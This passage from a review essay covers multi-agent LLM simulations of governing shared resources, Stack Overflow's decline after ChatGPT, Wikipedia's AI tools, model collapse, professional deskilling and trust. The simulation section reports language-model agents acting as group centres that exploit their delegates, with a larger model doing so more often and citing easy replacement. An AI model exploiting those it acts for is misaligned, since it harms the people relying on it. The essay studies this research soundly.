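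With probability *α*, the delegate then notices and leaves. The remaining members have to split the cost among *m* − 1, so the centre's own share rises by *κ*/(*m* − 1) − *κ*/*m*, which equals *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). It pays this extra amount in every later round, and its expected loss is *αδ*ᴸ/(1 − *δ*) times that amount. The centre stays honest if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

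*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ/(*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ))

In the simulations, *α* is 1, *d* is 0.4, *δ* is 0.99 and *L* is 5, which makes the right-hand side about 48.5. The left-hand side is 42 with seven members and 56 with eight, so the largest accountable group has seven. A centre with seven members that exploits one delegate gains 1.96 and expects to lose 2.26. With eight members, it expects to lose 1.70, because more members share the burden that the departing delegate used to carry.

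In this model, groups of three to seven make delegation worthwhile and give leaders reason not to exploit their delegates. Placing all 30 agents in such groups requires five to ten centres, so governance by many centres is the only way to combine full delegation with accountability. The upper limit on group size falls to five if exploited delegates notice and leave only half the time, or if epochs last ten rounds. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chilean fishers often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap, and much smaller ones without it.

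### Why leaving didn't discipline the centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna play the game in ten runs of 20 epochs. Five runs began with all agents under one centre, and the other five began with all agents independent. Exploited delegates always left at the end of the epoch.

| Result | One centre at the start | All independent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
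| Delegates' rounds under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres of a viable size coexisted in 117 of 200 epochs, but the groups kept growing, losing members and forming again. Some reached 14 members. Centres took nearly all the gains overall. In the runs that began with one centre, they took more than the total gains, which left the delegates collectively worse off than if each had stayed independent.

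The formula assumes that nobody replaces a delegate who leaves. In the simulations, centres could attract other agents, and those who had left might get the chance to return. If a replacement arrives after one epoch, a centre with seven members still gains 1.96 by cheating one delegate, but its expected loss drops from 2.26 to 0.11. With replacements arriving that quickly, only a group of two could keep its centre honest, and a group of two isn't worth joining.

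New recruits also couldn't check a centre's record, because each agent knew only how centres had treated it. A cattle owner who mistreats his herders can likewise keep hiring new ones if nobody hears about it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that reputation, auditing or agents leaving together could make larger groups accountable, but they didn't test these.

They also showed 1,988 of the centres' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol chose to exploit at least one more delegate in 41.8 per cent of cases, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. When only Sol did so, its explanations mostly emphasised that new or returning members would fill the gap, while Luna's emphasised the higher costs after a delegate left. A model's written explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, but these explanations match what the arithmetic predicts.

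### From simulated agents to deployed ones

Small changes in wording can change the results greatly. In Rehm's votes under the worst scarcity, 34 per cent of agents accepted their own expulsion when the prompt had no added note. Adding a note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that GovSim agents generally managed the lake better when their prompts described them as friendly rather than hostile. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral gave different results from not mentioning relations at all. A survival rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and real users will write all kinds of prompts.

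Most of these groups also consisted of copies of one model. Copies may agree more easily because they reason alike, or they may all make the same mistake in the same month. On the open web, however, agents from competing companies interact. Willis and colleagues mixed three models, but their agents couldn't talk to each other.

The samples are small. Borah's and Rehm's main experiments used five runs per model and condition, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 200 epochs come from only ten runs, with each epoch affecting the next. Many of the models are also small or old. GPT-4o, the most cooperative in Borah's unequal games, dates from 2024. Newer models may plan better, but Sol's record as a centre is a reason not to assume that more capable models will share more fairly.

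The agents in these games have no human owners. They go hungry, bear the losses and vote on their own behalf. A deployed agent has a user who gets the benefit, can change its instructions and can deploy many more like it. Only Willis and colleagues represent users, and those users only copy whatever succeeds. These simulations can show how a rule might fail, but not how often deployed agents will exhaust a real resource.

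### Do groups of agents need institutions?

Huang, Truong and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that individually aligned agents can still cause harm together when they share a finite resource. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that training a model on human ratings may not be enough once it acts as an agent. It argues that alignment research should cover roles, incentives and accountability across the whole system. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes seven principles for such institutions and calls for systematic comparisons between them.

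The energy reserve example supports the argument because the group exhausted the reserve even though every agent pursued the harmless goal it was given. But selfish users who planned further ahead would have preserved the reserve, so better planning might have been enough. In Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, groups using only group-minded strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size, up to 256 members. Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only half the possible welfare in groups of 64, so group-minded strategies weren't always enough. When users could copy successful strategies, selfish ones spread. An institution could address that by making selfishness less profitable. Training each model separately might not, because users would still choose the instructions.

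There is less evidence that institutions would solve the problem. Rehm's agents gained from making laws only when fish were plentiful, and even that result is uncertain. The right of Borah's king to take everything is also an institution, and it ruined pools that the same models had managed well as equals. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' delegates could choose among several centres and always left after being exploited, yet at best they kept 8.1 per cent of the gains. A direct test would have to vary both the agents' goals and the institution in the same commons, and none of these simulations did.

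Huang and colleagues want people to have a say in the values that such institutions embody, even if AI systems eventually design and run them. This is harder when each agent represents a user. If an agent votes for its own expulsion from a shared service, it may save the service for everyone else, but its user loses access and may never have agreed to the vote.

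## What has happened to the web as a knowledge commons

Someone has to make each web page, whereas the fish in the simulated lakes multiplied every month on their own. *The Knowledge Commons Framework* (Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison, 2017) builds on this difference and adapts the IAD framework to knowledge commons, in which a community governs the information or knowledge it produces and shares. A fishing village mainly has to limit its catch, but Wikipedia's volunteers have to keep people writing and check what they write.

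Knowledge differs from a pasture in other ways too. A pasture has natural edges, but people have to build the boundaries around knowledge, for instance with a patent or a login page. Villagers already live beside their pasture, whereas the people who write an encyclopedia come together to write it. Reading an article doesn't use it up, but writing it takes scarce time and money. In *Knowledge commons*, Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2019) note that knowledge typically lacks the features of a common-pool resource, and they use "commons" to mean the way a community governs what it shares.

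*A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2005), a draft of a chapter published in 2007, stays closer to the study of fisheries. It divides a knowledge commons into facilities (such as libraries and servers), artifacts (such as books and web pages), and the ideas those artifacts contain. AI delegation affects the first two. Crawlers put load on servers. People who ask a chatbot instead of a public site create fewer new pages, while AI-written text adds pages that somebody has to check. None of this uses up an idea, but an idea does other people little good if nobody writes it down or if readers can't find it among worthless pages.

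### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers ask and answer questions and vote on each other's posts. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, could answer many of the same questions in private. Posting on the site had already fallen from about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022, so simply comparing activity before and after the release would overstate ChatGPT's effect.

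del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, an early version of a 2024 article, therefore compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, Segmentfault, whose users mostly live where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The researchers allowed each site its own long-term trend and asked how much further Stack Overflow fell than the others once ChatGPT was out.

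On average, Stack Overflow had 15.6 per cent fewer posts than the comparison implied, and the gap had reached about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. The standard error of the average gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 25 per cent. Questions alone fell by less, about 12 per cent, and that drop was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Kallel and El Louadi describe the 25 per cent gap as a fall in questions, but it covers answers too. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway, which would make the comparison understate ChatGPT's effect.

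Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. At the earlier rate of decline, about 7,000 a year, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to check whether ChatGPT had displaced only poor questions. If it had, the average score of the remaining posts should have risen, but posts received about as many votes for and against as before. This suggests that good questions were lost too, but it isn't decisive, because a site with fewer visitors may also have fewer voters, which could hide an improvement.

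Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, looked at the questions themselves over a longer period, from 2020 to 2025. They sampled 30 questions a day about the programming language Python and had an AI model grade their difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33 per cent were basic and 53 per cent intermediate. Three years after its release, those shares had fallen to about 7 and 35 per cent, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15 to 54 per cent. The code in the questions also became more complex.

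The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where language models had plenty of text to learn from. Rare topics came to make up a larger share of questions. Among 30 programming languages, the most widely discussed changed most. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis of topics for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift, which makes a slow change unrelated to AI a less likely explanation.

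These are shares, so they don't show that people now ask more advanced questions. The share of advanced questions grew about 3.6-fold, but if the total number of questions fell by more than 72 per cent, the number of advanced questions fell too. People may also turn to the site only after a chatbot has failed them, and some of the complex code they post may have come from the chatbot.

The view that trivial questions vanished is partly right. Stack Overflow's archive already answers many easy questions about Python, so losing another such answer hurts readers less than losing one about an obscure database. But easy questions can still be useful, because software changes and a beginner who finds a five-year-old answer may need someone to say that it no longer works.

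The mix of people answering questions has changed too. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after. Users who had mostly answered questions in the first year, about 2 per cent of all users, posted fewer answers in the second, while those who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more.

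These new answerers seem to have used AI. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer about 54,600 of the site's questions and measured how closely users' answers resembled its own. The resemblance grew among people who had previously asked more than they answered. Askers accepted a smaller share of this group's answers than before, and a larger share of those from established answerers. Resemblance doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular answer, but the pattern suggests that AI made it easier to post answers without making it as easy to post good ones.

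### Private answers and public archives

The missing posts may have moved into private chats or companies' internal wikis. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no measurement from a single site can distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge. The difference matters for what programmers know, but less for the public archive, which loses the exchange either way. Other users can't correct a private chat, as Kim and colleagues observe, and the next person with the same problem can't find it.

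Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that OpenAI owns people's conversations with ChatGPT and could use them to improve its models, while rivals have less public text to learn from. The knowledge would then survive, but people would have to get it from the company.

A general loss of interest in online communities doesn't fit the evidence well. Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for company and discussion. Kim and colleagues cite another study, which found that newcomers to Reddit posted more in factual forums after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because the chatbot helped them write.

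### Wikipedia's readers and its servers

Wikipedia shows less sign of damage. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which ChatGPT's effect on readership varied by topic and its effect on editing was slight. One study cited by Kim and colleagues found that views and edits fell more for articles whose content ChatGPT could closely reproduce. This comparison between articles doesn't measure how many readers Wikipedia lost overall.

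Stack Overflow and Wikipedia may differ because of how people contribute. On Stack Overflow, a person who needs help has to post a question, which adds to the archive. If she asks a chatbot instead, the archive loses the question immediately. Most people who read a Wikipedia article were never going to edit it, but losing readers would reduce the number who eventually become editors, which could take years to show.

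Crawlers have had a more immediate effect. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The Foundation's content is free to use, but the Foundation has to pay for the infrastructure that serves it. In April 2025 it reported that crawlers accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, and the Foundation had trouble serving human readers at busy times.

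The 65 per cent is a share of the traffic that takes the most work to deliver, not of all traffic. A website can keep copies of its popular pages ready to send, but a crawler that reads everything also requests pages that hardly anyone visits, and those take more work to deliver. This is ordinary overuse of a facility. It takes money that the Foundation could spend on other things, though it deletes no articles.

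### AI text in the next model's training data

AI-written text is also entering Wikipedia. Song and colleagues cite estimates from detection software that it makes up a growing share of new articles. Such software makes mistakes and can't detect whether an editor checked the text before publishing it. Unchecked text is more worrying because readers may believe it and developers may train new models on it.

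Training a model on earlier models' output can degrade it, a problem known as model collapse. Kallel and El Louadi describe experiments by Shumailov and others in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lost the rarer parts of what they had learned. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 pages written by the previous one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those pages mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it.

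The outcome is different if AI text joins the human text instead of replacing it. Once a page about the disease is in the collection, it stays there. Errors also build up more slowly. Imagine that each model estimates some average from a batch of pages, and that each new batch brings a random error with variance *v*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after *k* generations the variance is *kv*. If every batch joins the earlier ones, the newest makes up only 1/*k* of the data, and the variance is

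*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²)

This sum never exceeds about 1.65*v*. After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times the original when each batch replaces the last, but only 1.63 times when the batches accumulate.

Old web pages don't disappear when new ones go up, and developers can keep earlier collections, so accumulation better describes most existing knowledge. But the calculation holds only if the world stays the same. Pages from 2020 contain nothing about a programming language invented in 2027. If people stop writing about new things and AI text fills the gap, it replaces human text on those subjects. The Stack Overflow evidence is fairly reassuring here, because Kim and colleagues found that established answerers increasingly asked about new and emerging topics.

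### Bans and review rules

Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). The ban sets a boundary on what people may contribute. Han and colleagues call its enforcement imperfect, and some users' answers have grown more like GPT-3.5's, which suggests the same. Moderators have trouble proving AI use, as curl's maintainers did.

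English Wikipedia allows AI only under narrow conditions. Volunteers run a cleanup project, and a special rule permits quick deletion of machine-written pages that nobody has reviewed. The rule focuses on whether a person has checked the page, which matters more to readers than who drafted it. *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) likewise extends monitoring from users to the quality of the data itself.

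Strict review is hardest on beginners. Song and colleagues cite an interview study in which AI let newcomers to Wikipedia attempt difficult edits before they had learned to judge the results. Experienced editors could judge the results because they knew the community's standards.

Editors also have some power over the organisation that hosts them. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began a trial of AI-written article summaries and paused it within days because editors objected strongly. Their influence fits Ostrom's third principle, a say in the rules, which doesn't require a formal vote.

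### Korean Wikipedia's own AI tool

Korean Wikipedia's editors decided for themselves how to adopt a language model. One editor estimated that the Korean edition had about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5 per cent as many active contributors, and translating from English was slow. A volunteer built WikiVault, with money and testing from Wikimedia Korea, to translate articles while preserving their links and references. From May 2025, editors could turn it on in their settings. The developers made it opt-in so that a crowd of users wouldn't leave the community with a mass of articles to clean up.

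Song and colleagues studied the edit records for the first ten months and interviewed ten of the tool's users. Only 55 editors used it, but they created 7,607 articles with it, an average of 138 each and 11 per cent of all new articles. Their WikiVault edits made up 0.63 per cent of all edits but supplied 27 per cent of all added text. Nearly 80 per cent of the 55 editors had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried the tool, so it mostly increased the output of experienced editors and brought in few new ones.

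Editors published translations faster than they reviewed them. One editor said he usually published a translation at once and planned to check it later, and another counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Volunteers set up a separate list for WikiVault articles and a team to work through it. The backlog remained, and one editor, who feared that others would demand a complete ban on AI, proposed a limit instead. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit for each user on 23 February 2026.

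Törbel also limited each farmer's cows, but it tied the limit to how many he could feed over the winter. A rule closer to Törbel's would let editors publish new translations only after reviewing their earlier ones. The study's data end on the day the translation limit began, so they can't show whether it shortened the backlog.

Monitoring worked better than it had at curl because it didn't depend on people admitting they had used AI. The software automatically labeled every WikiVault edit, so editors could count the unreviewed articles and use that number in their debate. The label covers only this tool, though, so text that someone copies from an ordinary chatbot doesn't have one.

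The quality of the articles is harder to judge. Song and colleagues matched WikiVault's new articles with others from the same week on similar subjects. The WikiVault articles were 68 per cent longer. They were also 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed in the week they were created, which could mean that they contained more mistakes or that their authors tidied them up. Nobody in the study checked the articles' accuracy, and all ten people interviewed had chosen to use the tool.

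An English article reflects English-speaking editors' decisions about what matters and what readers already know, and a translation carries those decisions over. Some Korean editors also feared that their encyclopedia would come to mirror the English one, so they organised events to write about local subjects. One editor travelled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and gather material. The amount of new text in articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly steady over the period.

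### Crawler permissions, licences and payment

A website can use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers it allows and where they may go, but a crawler can ignore the file or give a false name. Noroozian and colleagues cite research that found a sharp rise in robots.txt restrictions by 2024. Some sites now also pay companies to block crawlers.

Robots.txt identifies crawlers by name, which is a poor guide to their purpose. A site owner may welcome a search engine, a historian's archive and a medical researcher while objecting to a company that trains commercial models. Ruhaak and colleagues recommend that a data commons start from a clear purpose when it decides who may use its data, but robots.txt cannot reliably express one. Owners who block crawlers broadly also shut out archives and researchers. Noroozian and colleagues want standards that at least distinguish AI training, search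 and archiving. Several technical bodies are working on such standards, though even precise ones need someone to enforce them.

Licences could have legal force. Creative Commons licences, the standard terms for sharing work openly, were meant to spread it, and they don't let authors specify whether AI developers may train on it. Creative Commons has begun a project, CC Signals, to let people express such preferences. A licence would still be hard to enforce against a developer who doesn't disclose the training data. It also can't easily undo past use, because removing one source's influence from a finished model is difficult, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

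Paid access comes closest to Ostrom's principle that benefits should be in proportion to contributions. A host could charge for each page fetched or sell a steady feed of its text. In 2024 OpenAI and Stack Overflow formed a partnership to bring the site's knowledge into OpenAI's models. The company that owns the site made the agreement, although volunteers had written the answers. With Wikipedia, it isn't clear who should receive the money on its contributors' behalf. Payment can cover servers and staff, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep posting questions. Fees may also favour the largest AI companies, which can afford them more easily than a university or a new competitor can.

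| Response | Design principle it supplies | Who can enforce it | What it costs in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-written posts | Clear boundaries | Moderators, though proof is rare | Honest writers lose a useful tool or face false accusations |
| Quick deletion of unreviewed AI pages | Accountable monitoring | Editors who patrol new pages | Beginners are more likely to see their work deleted |
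| WikiVault's labels and daily limit | Accountable monitoring; a say in the rules | The site's own software, for this tool only | Useful translations appear more slowly |
| robots.txt | Clear boundaries | Nobody, if a crawler ignores it | Archives and researchers may be shut out |
| Blocking software | Clear boundaries, with exclusion as a penalty | The site's owner or a hired company | The same, but harder to get round |
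| Licences with terms for AI training | Rules that fit local conditions | Rights-holders, through the courts | Text once free for any use carries conditions |
| Paid access | Benefits in proportion to contributions | A host able to block those who don't pay | Small developers and researchers may be priced out |

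## Human expertise as a shared stock

Most users of Korean Wikipedia's translation tool were experienced editors who knew what a good article looks like. Professions that use AI need such people too, and somebody has to train them. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that AI could interrupt this training. (Kallel and El Louadi's paper has the same main title but is a separate work.)

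Lovett argues that a firm that replaces its juniors with AI keeps all the savings, while every employer in the profession shares the loss of future experts. Each firm therefore plans to hire experts later instead of training them. This plan looks safe for years, because the experts now on the market began their training 5 to 20 years ago.

Firms also need experts to check what the AI produces. Almost anyone can spot nonsense or bad formatting, but noticing a plausible but wrong diagnosis takes knowledge that people acquire by doing the work, including the routine early work that AI now does. Lovett adds that the same loss of expertise could happen in firms that keep their juniors, if the AI does the hard thinking for them, and that employment figures wouldn't show it.

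Nobody has yet observed the depletion of a whole profession. Lovett calls it a prediction and says most professions show no measurable disruption in hiring.

### Pasture or poaching?

Lovett describes firms as taking experts from a shrinking pool, but also calls the pool "non-rivalrous in access", meaning that one firm's use leaves no less for others. Experts have limited hours, which employers pay for, but a day's work doesn't remove a radiologist from the pool the way catching a fish removes it from a fishery. The pool shrinks because too few people enter it, so the problem is a failure of provision rather than overuse.

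Economists have long known that employers are reluctant to train workers whom rivals can hire. In 1964 Gary Becker distinguished skills useful only to a worker's current employer from general skills she can take elsewhere. He argued that trainees would in effect pay for their own general training by accepting low wages.

Suppose a junior does work worth $50,000 a year and takes up $20,000 of her seniors' time. The firm can pay her $30,000 and break even, even if she leaves on the day she qualifies. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, having her do it saves only $5,000, so the firm loses $15,000 before paying her. Rivals are no more likely to poach her than before, but her work no longer pays for her training. Lovett calls the old arrangement "accidental alignment", because firms trained new professionals only as a side effect of getting routine work done. The model of knowledge collapse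 relies on a similar by-product.

If poaching were the whole problem, firms could share the cost of training. But if AI has also taken over the juniors' work, someone has to set aside real cases for learners, even when AI could handle them faster. Those cases are the part of the problem most like a shared pasture, because there may not be enough for everyone who needs practice.

### Fifteen years of low intake

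A hypothetical profession has 30,000 experts, each of whom trains for 10 years and then works for 30. Nobody drops out, and the experts' ages are evenly spread, so 1,000 retire each year and 1,000 new experts replace them. Firms then halve their intake of trainees, and restore it 15 years later, when the shortage is obvious.

| Year | Trainees entering per year | Newly qualified per year | Experts |
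|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (intake halved) | 500 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 30,000 |
| 15 (intake restored) | 1,000 | 500 | 27,500 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22,500 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 22,500 |
| 55 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |

The number of experts doesn't change for the first ten years. By year 15 it has fallen by 8 per cent, and because trainees who start then need ten years to qualify, it keeps falling until a quarter of the experts are gone. It stays there until year 40, when the small cohorts start to retire. Fifteen years of low intake have caused 45 years of shortage. The profession could recover sooner by training more than 1,000 people a year, though it would have fewer experts to teach them.

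Real professions can also recruit from abroad or persuade people to retire later. Lovett expects that if firms cut entry-level jobs from 2023, there would be fewer experienced workers between 2030 and 2045.

### Unaided skill after AI use

The most direct clinical evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and co-authors studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage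 points.

The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill. It also notes that the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, that three months is a short period, and that a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI use, 26.7 per cent during it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after AI use was no better than their rate before it.

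The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because a moderate drop in detection after AI use is consistent with both. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the 95 per cent range for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish range, which is for adenomas, runs from 47 to 11 per cent lower. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better only while the AI was on. This supports Lovett's milder claim that good performance with AI needn't mean greater skill without it, but doesn't show that AI made anyone worse.

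All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Polish ones were experienced, so neither study covers people who learned with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied such people in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that they later did better than conventionally trained colleagues, but the study had only six endoscopists.

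Experiments outside endoscopy have also had mixed results. Lovett cites one by Wiles and others in which people did better at a skill-building task while they had AI, but not afterwards without it. In another, by Vicente and Matute, 80.7 per cent of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations, yet participants went on following bad advice. Knowing enough to spot an AI's mistakes may therefore not stop people from acting on them. But in a trial by Everett and others, doctors' diagnoses improved when the workflow made them engage actively with the AI's reasoning, so how people use AI may matter more to their skill than whether they use it.

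### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect and tracked employment using records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap includes both the jobs lost and the growth that did not happen.

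Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Both findings are what we would expect if Lovett is right.

However, the gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks when other factors are taken into account. Adjusting for remote work reduces it to 15 points, and adjusting instead for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. Adjusting for both, along with exposure to interest rates, reduces it to 8, which could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be replacing exactly the knowledge that colleges teach.

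The ADP firms may also be unusual. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds no general shift away from juniors across technical roles, but it does find that junior hiring fell by about 16 per cent in coding-heavy roles relative to roles with less coding.

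### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work also spread shortly before the fall in junior hiring, and it makes beginners harder to supervise and teach. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (correlation 0.77). Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, relative to low exposure. When Lambert and Schindler analyse the two together, the effect of remote work remains, but that of AI shrinks sharply and is often undetectable.

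Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found an effect of AI. They attributed the disagreement to the different data. Peter Cappelli, who has criticised remote work, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler measure both remote work and AI only indirectly.

The timing suggests that AI is not the sole cause of the fall in junior hiring. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that graduates were already taking longer to find AI-exposed jobs before the release. But these occupations had boomed during the pandemic. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' relative position in them had returned to its earlier level by November 2022 and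 has kept falling since.

Other researchers see no distinct effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites studies by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found no distinct fall in junior hiring and no higher unemployment after language models arrived. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

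Whether AI or remote work keeps beginners out makes little difference to the future number of experts, but the remedies differ. Managers can bring juniors and seniors into the office on the same days fairly cheaply, while replacing the work that used to pay for training is much more expensive. The size of the fall in intake also matters. In the imaginary profession, a permanent 11 per cent cut would reduce the number of experts by less than 4 per cent after 20 years.

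### Chambers, levies and licences

Germany treats training partly as a shared burden. Firms must belong to a local chamber, which registers apprenticeship contracts, checks that employers are fit to train and runs the final examinations. In Ostrom's terms, the chambers supply boundaries and monitors. Firms still choose whether to take apprentices, and many do, although rivals can later hire the people they train. One reason, which Lovett takes from labour economists, is that employers can profit from general training when it raises productivity more than pay. The system has lasted for generations, but it also depends on apprentices doing useful work, which AI may take away.

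A training levy also charges firms that don't train anyone. Since 2017, large British employers have paid 0.5 per cent of their pay bill above £3 million into an apprenticeship levy, and they can use the money for approved training. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the levy's first full year. Other funding rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not have caused the fall, but it didn't guarantee more beginners. Firms could also spend the money on training people they already employed. A levy meant to renew a profession would have to pay for new entrants specifically.

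Licensing rules guarantee some practice. A hospital can't employ a surgeon who hasn't spent years operating under supervision, so somebody has to provide that training. However, a count of hours or procedures is a poor measure of skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did about 190 colonoscopies each in the first two phases, with no detectable lasting improvement in how often they found polyps. Hours spent with AI switched on may also count towards a licence without teaching much.

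Lovett suggests periods of practice without AI for beginners and regular tests without it for everyone. He offers both ideas as hypotheses and suggests researching how countries with strong apprenticeships are coping with AI. Programming has the most specific evidence of reduced junior hiring, but it has few existing institutions that could introduce such measures, because programmers usually need no licence and their professional associations are weak.

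### If AI no longer needs checking

All this matters less if AI becomes reliable enough to work without experts. Lovett accepts that his argument would then no longer apply, and that the problem would be displaced workers instead. Even if AI still needs experts, it could reduce the number needed. If it let each expert do a third more work, the 22,500 experts left in the imaginary profession could do the work of 30,000. But they would fall behind if AI also produced much more work for them to check.

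How much checking a field needs depends partly on whether mistakes become obvious on their own. Tests can show that a program is broken without an expert watching. A bad clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years unless someone who knows the law catches it. An AI that is right 99 times out of 100 may be the hardest case, since catching the remaining error still takes an expert, but errors are too rare to give beginners much practice.

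Firms have to decide how many people to train this year without knowing how reliable AI will be when those trainees qualify. Training too many would waste money and, worse, up to ten years of some people's working lives. Training too few could cause a shortage lasting decades. A profession can reduce both risks by keeping a smaller intake and teaching skills that are also useful elsewhere, but no single firm has much reason to pay for that.

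## Trust as a shared resource

Few patients can judge a surgeon's skill. They let her operate partly because a hospital employs her, which is trust in an institution, and partly because they expect most people to be what they claim to be, which is generalized trust. Trustworthiness is whether the surgeon and the hospital deserve that trust. AI could make messages less trustworthy without readers noticing, or make readers suspicious while senders stay as honest as before.

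### How deception uses up trust

Imagine a website where strangers sell second-hand cameras. A camera is worth $100 to a buyer, and honest sellers won't accept less than $95. Buyers can't tell from a listing whether the camera exists. If 2 per cent of listings are fake, a careful buyer will pay only $98, so every honest seller loses $2 while each cheat keeps almost the whole price. Once more than 5 per cent are fake, the price falls below $95, the honest sellers leave and nobody gets a camera. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for used cars.

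The cheats would also do better if they stayed few, but each newcomer considers only his own gain, like Hardin's herder. The effort of cheating limits their number and so protects buyers' trust, much as gravity protected the water in Iran's qanats. If a convincing fake listing takes $96 worth of somebody's time, cheats stop arriving when 4 per cent of listings are fake, and the market survives. If AI cuts that cost to $1, they keep arriving past 5 per cent.

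### Trust that grows with use

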